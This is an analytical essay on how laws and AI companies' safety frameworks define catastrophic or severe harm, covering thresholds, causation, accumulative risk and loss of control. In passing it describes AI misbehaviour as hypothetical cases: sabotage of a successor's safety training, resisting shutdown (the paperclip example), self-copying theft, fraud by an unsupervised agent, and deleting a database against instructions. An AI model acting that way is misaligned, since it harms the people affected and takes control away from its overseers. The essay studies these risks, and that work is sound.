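The bill does not specify, however, how much money should offset a death or whether a company's profits count as benefits. It also does not require the people who benefit to be the ones who bear the risk. Developers can usually describe the benefits in detail, with customers and sales forecasts, but an estimate of the chance that a model will help cause a pandemic may be little more than a guess. An evaluator who underestimates that chance by a factor of ten could approve a model that should have failed. The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could settle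 some of these questions in the regulations that the bill requires within 180 days.

If a model failed the test, the evaluator would recommend corrections, and the company would have to respond in writing within 14 days. Failing would not automatically stop the model. The company could be fined for obstructing the evaluator or missing a report, but not simply for having an unacceptable level of risk.

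### The dispute over Anthropic's draft

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy advocacy group, criticised the AEGIS draft. Anthony Cimino replied that the number comes from California law and that the draft does not change liability.

Cimino is right about where the number comes from, but California uses it for a different purpose. Under SB 53, it determines which dangers a company has to study and disclose, while smaller ones remain subject to other laws. Under AEGIS, it would limit when the government may intervene. A high threshold in a reporting law means the public gets less information, but in a law on stopping models it can prevent officials from acting to stop a smaller disaster.

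Liability is a partial answer. If the payments model caused $600 million in damage, the banks could still sue, and that prospect gives the company a reason to be careful. But a lawsuit normally compensates people after a loss. It does little for the dead, and the company might not have enough money to pay everyone. The FRONTIER Act would also limit liability by protecting licensed evaluators from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless they caused death or serious injury through wilful misconduct.

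There is a reasonable case for requiring a high threshold and a judge. Stopping a model could ruin a company and disrupt the many businesses that rely on it, and a government might use the power against a company it disliked. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA. Even with a lower threshold, though, a judge could guard against abuse. As another compromise, the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary act first but makes the order expire.

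In a statement to Politico, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, an Anthropic spokesperson called the draft's provisions "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". The company does not present the draft as a way to weaken oversight, and points out that it would require testing, public reporting and independent evaluation, none of which depends on a judge's approval.

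In The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, calls Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and "more than other frontier labs have done", but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. The texts support his view that it is weaker, at least on the power to stop a model. AEGIS has a shorter list of causes and would require the Commerce Department to get a judge's permission, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the department act alone.

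A stronger emergency power does not necessarily make a bill better overall. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws. The FRONTIER Act as introduced and AEGIS would both override state rules on catastrophic risk, including much of the California law their threshold comes from. Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law", so its position depends on whether AEGIS is strong enough to replace state laws.

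### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

Senators from both parties spent part of 2026 negotiating a separate bill. In mid-September they were considering a duty of care that would let the Commerce Secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the negotiators also wanted a power to block unsafe models and to override state AI laws. A duty of care concerns a company's behavior as well as the damage it might cause, so depending on its wording, the duty could apply to the $600 million model even without a chance of greater damage.

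The talks already faced disputes over how far the legislation should go, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September and that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election. Senators left for the election recess without advancing a broad AI package.

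Some Democrats then proposed their own plans. On 7 October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed federal standards for AI systems capable of catastrophic harm. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* explains that independent auditors would have to verify a developer's safeguards before it released a covered model, so officials would depend less on an emergency order afterwards. Mark Warner and two other Democratic senators introduced a separate AI risk bill, which PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* covers. A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban the release of systems with certain abilities, such as continuing to operate when a human tries to shut them down, so it would not rely on forecasts of damage.

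The Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, though Donald Trump remains president and could veto a bill. Trahan has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act since then. The new version, which she summarized on 19 November, would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal law does, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. On 1 December, Lau, Frame and colleagues wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

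H.R. 9925 had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, but it will lapse and have to be reintroduced if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January. AEGIS was still an early, private draft when Baker Botts described it on 5 November, and no member of Congress appears to have introduced it since. The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law on 2 December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

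## Severe harm in the AI companies' own frameworks

Without a federal law, the decision to hold back a dangerous model rests mainly with the company that built it. Many developers have written frontier safety frameworks that explain how they will make this decision. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of these frameworks. In each, the company names the capabilities that would pose a severe risk and the protections those capabilities would require. The companies agree less about what counts as severe, and some give no numerical threshold.

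### What each company means by severe

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. As in California's SB 53, either is enough, and deaths and injuries are counted together. "Economic damage" is broader than SB 53's property damage and presumably includes lost output. The 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* had the same dollar figure but referred only to "many individuals" rather than thousands of people.

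Anthropic has moved away from using numbers to describe catastrophic risks. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) defined them as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly caused and that "wouldn't have occurred without it".

The version in force since July 2026 omits the figures and this test of causation from its definition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) applies the term to the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and addresses statutory definitions, including California's, in separate compliance documents.

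Anthropic does set a benchmark for one danger, new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. To meet it, the weapons must have the potential for consequences at least comparable to those of Covid-19, which killed 6 to 20 million people by the estimate Stauffer and colleagues used. That is hundreds or thousands of times the death toll in the 2023 definition. For known weapons, Anthropic requires only "serious potential for catastrophic damages", which could be far smaller.

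Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) addresses "severe risks". It relies on Critical Capability Levels, which Google DeepMind (2025) defined as the levels at which a model without protections may pose a "heightened risk of severe harm". That definition includes no number, so severe harm could begin at 50 deaths or 50,000.

Meta replaced its older framework in April 2026 (*Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, 2026). Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* defines catastrophic outcomes in three domains: cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks, and loss of control. The definition doesn't include a minimum size for these outcomes. METR also includes the Risk Management Framework of xAI, which makes the Grok models, among the twelve.

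### Would the harm have happened anyway?

Anthropic's 2023 definition contained a counterfactual test, which compares what happened with what would have happened if the model had not existed. SB 53 requires only that the model materially contribute to the harm.

If a model supplies a necessary step in a group's nerve gas attack that a hired chemist could also have supplied, the model has contributed materially. But its contribution fails the counterfactual test, because the group would have gone ahead with the chemist's help.

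The test becomes harder to meet as more companies build capable models, because each company can say that the group would have got the same answer from a rival's model. Anthropic anticipated this problem when it explained how to measure the risk a model adds. Its baseline included search engines and textbooks but excluded other companies' language models, because a rival's dangerous model would not make it acceptable for Anthropic to release one too.

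A counterfactual test on its own can also be too easy to meet. If a bomber caught the only train because a chatbot gave him the timetable, the bombing would not have occurred without the chatbot, even though the timetable contributed little to the harm. Anthropic's requirement that the model *directly* cause the harm excludes such cases. Requiring both direct and counterfactual causation is therefore stricter than requiring material contribution in almost any realistic case.

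OpenAI uses a counterfactual test for a different purpose, to choose which areas of capability to monitor. The harm must be "net new", meaning that people could not cause it without frontier AI, using existing tools such as those available in 2021. OpenAI compares the scale of the harm, the type of attacker and the cost. If a group could have killed 400 people without a model but can kill 4,000 with one, the larger attack may be net new even though the group would have attacked anyway. OpenAI applies the test before any harm occurs, so it does not have to reconstruct what a particular group could have done.

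Anthropic has also kept a counterfactual comparison in its current policy's capability threshold for new weapons. A model reaches the threshold if a well-funded team could use it to do work that, with only the best AI models of 2023, would require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. If Anthropic instead compared each model with the one before it, ten models in a row could each add a little help without any of them reaching the threshold, even if the total was enormous.

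For models that act against their developer's wishes, Anthropic instead considers whether sabotage leads to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". For example, a model might secretly weaken the safety training of its successor. Nobody would have died, so investigators would have to estimate how much the sabotage had raised the probability of a disaster.

### From a number of deaths to a decision

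A company can't test a model for "thousands of deaths". It has to translate that harm into something that evaluators can observe. OpenAI's rules for biological weapons show how this works:

1. OpenAI sets the threshold of harm at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
2. It describes a threat scenario, which it calls a threat model. In one, a person with basic technical training makes a known biological weapon.
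3. It decides what a model would have to be able to do for the scenario to become much more likely. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives such a person meaningful help beyond the tools of 2021.
4. It tests the model for that ability. Evaluators might, for example, ask it to find the mistake in a failed laboratory procedure.
5. It applies safeguards. A model at the High level needs protection against misuse before release and security against theft. A model at the higher "Critical" level needs safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

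OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a group of managers, recommends what to do. The company's leaders can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them.

The figure of thousands of deaths matters mostly at the beginning, when OpenAI chooses which areas to track closely. An area must meet five criteria: there is a plausible path from the capability to the harm, the capability can be measured, the harm is severe, the harm is net new, and the harm is either immediate or impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research meet all five. OpenAI puts nuclear and radiological weapons in a separate group for further study, even though a nuclear explosion could kill thousands of people.

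Once OpenAI has set the capability levels, evaluators ask whether a model can help a beginner make a weapon, and do not estimate how many people the weapon would kill. A model could reach the High level because it helps a beginner make a known chemical weapon, even if the most likely attack would kill 20 people.

Applying the test can require a lot of judgement. One of Anthropic's thresholds, for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research, can be met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that plausibly results from automation. Doubling means two years of normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year multiplies effective computing power by 9, so a year at twice the rate would multiply it by 9 × 9, or 81.

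In July 2026 Anthropic decided that AI tools would not meet this condition if they only offset a slowdown from other causes. In that case, progress might be much faster than without AI, but its overall rate would not have doubled. Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic declared in a filing with the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. The two statements are compatible because the policy also counts progress that Anthropic expects.

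Evaluators can also agree about the danger but disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but says it is plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

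On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it said Astra was its first model at that level. It began a limited release two days later.

The harm threshold was the general one of thousands of victims or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the 2025 framework's threat scenario, someone acting alone uses a model to break into military or industrial systems, or into OpenAI's own computers.

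A model reaches the Critical level if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches that level if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Tests for this level therefore measure the ability to attack, and a model can pass them without harming anyone.

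The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. Under that rule, OpenAI could release Astra only if it believed it had specified these. According to Axios, OpenAI planned to limit access to Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

In 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models' limitations had given it confidence that they were safe to release. Because of the finding, it can no longer rely on that argument for Astra's cyber capabilities, so safety depends on who can use them and whether OpenAI notices misuse.

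The finding does not include an estimate of deaths or damage. For that, someone would also need to know how likely an attacker is to get unrestricted access and attempt a large attack, how likely the attempt is to succeed, and how much harm it would do. The table shows three hypothetical cases in which a successful attack would kill 4,000 people:

| Security | Chance of an attempt in a year | Chance that it succeeds | Expected deaths in a year |
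|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.2 percent | 5 percent | 0.4 |
| Moderate | 2 percent | 5 percent | 4 |
| Thieves have copied the model | 50 percent | 5 percent | 100 |

The model's abilities are the same in every row, but the expected number of deaths varies by a factor of 250. The chance of success could also fall if defenders used the model to fix weaknesses first.

The finding is not reassuring, because losses from past cyberattacks are a poor guide to the harm that a model at OpenAI's Critical level could do. OpenAI reserves that level for a new type of threat with "no ready precedent".

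### Harms that fall between the thresholds

If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, OpenAI's threshold is about 40 times that of California's SB 53 for people and 200 times for money. At these minimum figures, OpenAI's threshold implies that one victim is equivalent to $100 million of damage, compared with about $20 million in SB 53.

OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would receive attention "commensurate with their magnitude". Another reason may be that its framework can require it to stop developing a model that reaches a threshold, whereas California requires a company to assess the risk and publish what it finds. If OpenAI stopped development over every capability that could contribute to $1 billion of damage, it might have to stop work on ordinary programming assistants.

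The nuclear, financial and national security sectors similarly separate manageable risks from those that need exceptional precautions, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. But a high threshold for severe harm is also convenient for a company, because it interrupts work less often. It is unclear from the frameworks how much this influenced the companies.

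Many large disasters fall between the two thresholds, but some severe harms fall outside California's definition altogether. The events below are hypothetical:

| Event | Within SB 53's definition? | Large enough for OpenAI's "severe harm"? |
|---|---|---|
| A model supplies the missing step for a nerve gas attack that kills 300 people and injures few others | Yes | No |
| An unsupervised agent carries out a cyberattack that destroys $40 billion of property | Yes | No |
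| A model helps a group design truck bombs that kill 3,000 people | No, because the law does not list ordinary explosives | Yes |
| A gang directs a model in an attack that halts $300 billion of production but damages little property | Probably not | Yes |

OpenAI writes that its safety work also covers many harms below its threshold for severe harm, and Anthropic deals with some smaller harms through its rules for users. Safeguards tied to a capability level may also cover smaller attacks, because a model that can help a beginner make nerve gas needs safeguards however many people the beginner intends to kill.

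Companies also write separate documents to comply with the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers "systemic risk", which includes any foreseeable and material risk that developing, storing, using or deploying its most advanced models will lead to severe harm. This wording is close to that of SB 53. When it published the document in May, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks. Its staff may therefore have to assess the same model under two sets of rules.

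### Who chooses the bar

Critics object that a company decides for itself what counts as severe, whether its model has reached that level and what to do about it. A review of Google's policy, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, found that the policy had improved overall but still relied on internal judgement "with limited external accountability".

Companies can also change their rules. In its framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this passage. Critics also objected that OpenAI no longer tracked persuasion as one of its main risks.

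In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. It now says it cannot commit to acting alone on its recommendations for the whole industry. It would delay a highly capable model if it had a significant lead, or if it had strong evidence that all competitors with such models had strong safety measures and it needed time to match them. In other cases it says only that it would strongly consider a pause. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a serious argument, but under this policy the same danger could lead to different decisions depending on what competitors do.

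Nathan Calvin of Encode, who also criticised Anthropic's legislative draft, objected to the company's separate compliance framework. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Calvin called it weaker than the Responsible Scaling Policy and said it had no binding provisions on the internal use of models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with a list of costly steps the company had taken for safety, including strict filters on biological requests and a delay to its Mythos model. These steps are evidence that Anthropic takes the risks seriously, but they do not show that it has set its thresholds correctly.

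A defender of the frameworks can reply that an internal threshold guides research and does not limit liability. A company uses it to decide which dangers to study first and which safeguards to build in advance. A company whose model contributed to 300 deaths could not defend itself in court merely by citing its own threshold of thousands of deaths. A high internal threshold also does not release a company from its duties under SB 53.

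This answers the fear that companies are writing their own legal immunity, but that is only part of the criticism, because the frameworks also influence which models a company releases and how well it protects them. Company policies can also shape the law. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes such frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

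Outside review is a partial remedy, because reviewers can check whether a company has applied its threshold honestly, but the company still chooses the threshold. Anthropic requires outside review when a risk report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and they can publish their disagreements. For its November review, METR had access to extensive private data. Anthropic could remove non-public information from the published text, but METR could disclose any removals and whether any findings depended on the removed information.

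## Harm that builds up without a single event

Most of the definitions discussed so far apply to events, whether the threshold is 51 victims or millions of deaths. But AI could also do great damage through changes too small or gradual to assign a date to. Many minor failures could weaken a society until an ordinary shock brought it down. People could also lose control of their institutions without any shock, or a model could take a modest sum from each of thousands of victims. Critics therefore argue that a definition covering only discrete events leaves out some of the worst things AI could do.

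### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The decisive hypothesis is that one abrupt, enormous event kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. This is the usual picture, and the paper quotes Toby Ord's description of a catastrophe as "a single decisive event". The accumulative hypothesis is that smaller disruptions gradually make society more fragile, until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

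Her main example of a decisive catastrophe is Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people, whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It tries to acquire computers, factories and energy because they would help it make more paperclips, and it tries to stop people from switching it off because then it would make none. Each success makes the next one easier and leaves people with fewer ways to intervene. The damage has one source, reaches every part of the economy and keeps accelerating.

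On the accumulative path, the damage comes from many AI systems. A government might use AI to watch its citizens. They resist, so it watches them more closely, and trust in public institutions declines. Meanwhile, automated trading makes markets less stable. At first, each problem stays within one part of society, which may partly recover. Then the problems start to make one another worse. For example, people who distrust their government are less likely to believe it when it says their savings are safe.

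Kasirzadeh sets a longer scenario in 2040. By then automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, faked videos have made it hard to establish what is true, and criminals control large networks of hijacked household devices. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, earlier disinformation makes it harder to restore order, and governments are too busy at home to help one another. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

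An event-based definition would cover this scenario, because the blackout is a discrete event with a clear date. But it is harder to explain what caused the catastrophe. In a society with stable markets and a trusted government, the same cyberattack might have caused only temporary disruption. If a hundred AI systems had each weakened society a little beforehand, perhaps only the system behind the cyberattack would pass a test of material contribution. Regulators who looked only for dangerous events would also miss the earlier damage during the years when they could still repair it.

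Kasirzadeh therefore recommends different precautions for the two kinds of risk. For decisive risks, she wants central oversight of the most advanced AI, with international monitoring like that for nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she wants a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for dangers to the whole banking system.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the rapid spread of Covid-19 and its economic effects showed. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread further than in the past, but it does not show that recovery would be impossible. Another objection is that nobody could track so many small effects. She answers that this complexity is a reason to monitor them, but she leaves open where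 the critical thresholds lie and which signals would give early warning. Until researchers know more about both, a monitoring body could report that society was becoming more fragile but not how close it was to collapse.

### Losing influence without a disaster

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes harm without a triggering event. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons: people steer them deliberately, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy, and these systems need people's work. The paper suggests that the second reason may matter more, but is easy to overlook because nobody has seen an economy or a state that could do without people's work.

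In the United States, about 60 percent of national output has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of output. Companies therefore have to pay people and sell them things they want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives even a dictator some reason to keep the population healthy and educated.

If AI could do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, a company that kept its human managers would lose business to one that replaced them. Wages would fall, and people would have less influence as customers. A government that got most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies would have less to lose by ignoring its citizens. The companies could also spend their growing wealth on lobbying and persuasion, making laws to protect human jobs harder to pass as the need for them grew.

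This process can happen without a disaster in any year. A ministry might let an AI system draft its budget, and ten years later its officials might no longer understand the budget well enough to change it. Each step could be lawful and even sensible at the time.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people stay rich but their share of influence shrinks. For example, if people's income doubled from $100 trillion to $200 trillion while the whole economy grew from $100 trillion to $10,000 trillion, their share of the economy would fall from 100 percent to 2 percent. In the absolute form, people can no longer meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

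Relative disempowerment would not meet the working definition of catastrophe, because it involves no discrete event and no large loss of life or economic potential. The economy would be producing far more than before, so dropping the word "discrete" would not be enough to include it. Kulveit and colleagues nevertheless consider permanent disempowerment an existential catastrophe, since humanity would have lost the ability to decide its own future. Absolute disempowerment could kill a great many people, but the deaths might come over decades and have no obvious single cause.

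Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both accounts for including only feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that societies also notice what is happening to them, quarrel about it and organise against it. They may even act on what they expect. If customers believe a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. Similarly, fear of losing control to AI could lead to strikes or bans well before AI had taken over much work. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society that comes from expecting very advanced AI, whether or not such AI ever arrives.

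The criticism is fair if the scenarios are read as forecasts, but Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They expect it to fail because those who hold back will lose out to those who don't. A country that banned AI managers, for example, might lose its industry to a neighbour that allowed them. The dispute is mainly about whether enough people and countries would resist together. If they tried, there might well be discrete events, such as a general strike or a civil war, even though the process behind them was gradual.

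Early evidence could also be misleading. In a simplified projection by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise for a while as automation spreads, then collapse before automation is complete. A decade of good pay would therefore fit their theory and a much more hopeful one equally well.

### A $2 billion fraud

Suppose an unsupervised AI agent persuades 10,000 people to send it $200,000 each by posing as their bank. The total is $2 billion, twice the monetary threshold in California's SB 53. California treats obtaining money by fraud as theft, which is one of the crimes SB 53 lists. Whether the fraud meets the law's definition then depends mostly on whether it is a "single incident", a phrase the law does not define.

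The answer could depend on the details, even though the victims lose the same amount. The table compares the final wording with a common-cause rule like the one PCS uses for computer failures.

| How the fraud happens | A single incident under SB 53? | One event under a common-cause rule? |
|---|---|---|
| One agent deceives all 10,000 people in a night | Almost certainly | Yes |
| One agent deceives about 37 people a day for nine months | Unclear | Yes |
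| 500 unconnected agents that run on the same model each deceive 20 people | Probably not | Only if the shared model counts as the cause |

In the nine-month version, a lawyer for the victims could point to one agent, one method and one continuous plan, while the company's lawyer could point to 10,000 conversations and 10,000 payments on different days. The legislature also removed "scheme, or course of conduct" from the July 2025 draft, which helps the company because that phrase described the nine-month fraud almost exactly.

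If the fraud counts as a single incident, the developer has to treat the chance of such a fraud as a catastrophic risk when it assesses a model. It also has to report the fraud to the state within 15 days. If the fraud counts as 10,000 incidents of $200,000 each, neither duty applies on this ground. Under the federal FRONTIER Act, which largely copies California's definition, how the fraud is counted might also determine whether the Secretary of Commerce could stop the model. The count would make no difference under OpenAI's framework, because $2 billion is far below "hundreds of billions".

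An insurance payout could also depend on whether the fraud counts as one event or many. Suppose a bank reimburses all the victims and has a policy that pays losses above $1 million per event, up to $500 million per event. The bank receives $500 million if the fraud is one event, but nothing if it is 10,000 events, because each loss is then below $1 million.

Banks and the police have nine months to notice and stop the slow fraud, whereas the overnight fraud is over before anyone can react. This is some reason to treat the slow version less severely and to respond differently while it is going on, but it hardly justifies leaving a possible $2 billion loss out of a risk assessment.

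Even if the fraud counted as one event, it might not be a catastrophe under the working definition. Fraud moves money from one person to another, so the economy as a whole loses much less than $2 billion unless victims close their businesses or people stop trusting online payments. SB 53 is broader because it counts the property victims lose, even though someone else now has it.

### Degrees of loss of control

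*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, grades cases in which people lose control of an AI system by severity and persistence, and does not require the harm to come from a single incident. Persistence depends on how hard it is both to stop the system and to interrupt the harm it has already set in motion. If an AI system released a virus, for example, engineers might shut the system down within an hour while the virus went on spreading for years.

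They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions of loss of control. Only 12 of these were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic cost. They then described three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes limited harm and is fairly easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great harm and is difficult to contain, but people can eventually do so, perhaps at great cost.
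- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

The boundary between the first two degrees is about $1.4 billion, the inflation-adjusted threshold for a cyberattack against data in the US government's *Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2011). The assessment's threshold for hurricanes and wildfires is only $100 million in direct losses. A hurricane that did $500 million in damage would therefore be a national-level event, while a loss of control that cost the same would be only a Deviation.

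Four of the 12 scenarios are Strict, eight are Bounded and none is a Deviation:

| Scenario | Estimated cost | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion | Strict |
| AI releases a virus that kills 25 to 35 percent of humanity | $120 trillion | Bounded |
| People have to shut down a network of automated companies, and decades of economic disruption follow | $16.7 trillion | Bounded |
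| AI helps terrorists start a pandemic on the scale of Covid-19 | $14.4 trillion | Bounded |
| A security system locks administrators out of American infrastructure | $13.3 trillion | Bounded |
| AI misreads Chinese manoeuvres and sets off a conflict | $5.5 trillion | Bounded |
| AI systems that run power grids cause long blackouts | $2.26 trillion | Bounded |
| An email assistant makes people anxious and distrustful | $6.32 billion a year | Bounded |
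| AI copies itself and steals billions from financial systems | $3 billion | Bounded |

The last scenario resembles the $2 billion fraud, which would also be Bounded if the agent had escaped its user's control. The classification would be the same whether the agent took one night or nine months. But if the police stopped the agent after 6,000 victims, the loss would be $1.2 billion and the fraud would be a Deviation.

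The email assistant is the clearest case of accumulated harm. Over the years it discourages people from writing plainly, and they become easier to offend. Stix and colleagues assume that the share of American adults with an anxiety disorder rises by one percentage point, or 2.74 million people, and that each costs $2,305 a year in medical care. That comes to well over $1.4 billion in a year but only about $527 million in a month. The degree of a slow harm can therefore depend on the period over which its costs are added up.

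Stix and colleagues infer from the missing Deviations that researchers use "loss of control" only for large harms, and that the term does not cover today's incidents. This is a reasonable conclusion about usage, but the lack of Deviations is weak evidence of how often small failures occur, since authors rarely write detailed scenarios about minor ones.

The estimates are also rougher than they look in the table. For extinction, Stix and colleagues averaged the world's total wealth with an older figure that values each life at $50,000, and they used the same value for the deaths in the $120 trillion pandemic. If the same value were applied to a smaller attack, it would take 28,000 deaths to reach $1.4 billion. An attack that killed 5,000 people could then be a Deviation by cost alone, which Stix and colleagues can't have intended.

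Another weakness is that they used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, because the scenarios gave too little detail to measure persistence separately. On their graph, a harm that ends in a second and one that lasts for years appear at the same point if they cost the same. They acknowledge that economic cost may not be a perfect measure.

They exclude human disempowerment as too uncertain, although two of their extinction scenarios come from writers who discuss permanent disempowerment and consider extinction a likely form of it. They also call loss of control a "creeping problem", because it may be hard to say when people lost control, especially before any damage appears. For example, an AI system could be beyond anyone's control for two years before it causes a blackout, and a record that starts with the blackout would leave out those two years.

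### Systemic risk in the EU, chronic risk in Britain

The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" for certain dangers from the most capable general-purpose models. The term covers actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely through the products and services that use a model. The definition does not require the harm to come from a single event or to cause a minimum number of deaths.

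In the EU, a sudden event is only one way for a systemic risk to cause harm. *Recital 110*, an explanatory passage of the Act, lists major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors, but also harm to democratic processes and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. It then adds bias, loss of privacy, and the risk that "a particular event" starts a chain reaction affecting a whole city or community.

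Suppose 200 banks use the same model to assess loan applications, and it wrongly rejects 3 percent more applicants from poor districts than from rich ones. No single rejection is a disaster, but after ten years those districts might have far fewer businesses and homeowners than they would otherwise have had. SB 53 would not cover this, and Drexel and Withers would probably leave it to ordinary regulators. Under the AI Act, it could be a systemic risk if the effect were large enough, and the model's developer would then have to assess and reduce it.

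It is harder to decide what such a broad term excludes. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, for example, describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix and colleagues note that, read literally, this includes a coding agent that deletes a database against instructions. They think the Code is not meant to cover such a case, because a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market. They are probably right, but "significant" has no numerical threshold, so two companies could reach different conclusions about the same model.

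The British government separates acute from chronic risks in its national risk planning. Acute risks, such as floods or terrorist attacks, are discrete events that may need an emergency response. Chronic risks, such as antibiotic resistance, are longer-term problems that gradually wear down the economy, communities or national security. In 2023 the government listed AI among the chronic risks.

This lets officials take a slow harm seriously without calling it an emergency. They can prepare for a flood with boats and evacuation plans, whereas growing dependence on AI may call for training, research and regulation. But AI belongs on both lists, and a chronic problem can make an acute one worse. If doctors relied on an AI system to read scans for ten years, they might no longer be able to read them when the system failed. Someone has to be responsible for the connection between the two risks,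 or each team may assume the other is handling it.

### The case for requiring an event

The main argument for defining catastrophe as a discrete event is practical. An event has a date, a cause and often a responsible party, and many institutions cannot work without these. A company with 15 days to report an incident has to know when that period begins, and a court has to identify who broke which rule. Gradual disempowerment might result from lawful decisions by thousands of companies, voters and ministries, in which case there would be nobody to fine.

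Insurers need to know when a harm happened, because a policy covers a fixed period, and what caused it, because a policy covers some dangers and excludes others. Forecasters need a question that somebody can settle. The question "Will a single AI-caused event kill more than 50 people before 2030?" will leave a few disputed cases. But if the question is whether people will have lost most of their influence over government by 2040, two forecasters could agree on every fact then and still disagree about the answer.

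Without some limit on which accumulated harms count, almost any popular product would also count as a catastrophe. An AI assistant with 100 million users that wasted $10 worth of each user's time every year would cost them $1 billion a year in total. Calling this a catastrophe would make the word useless for setting priorities.

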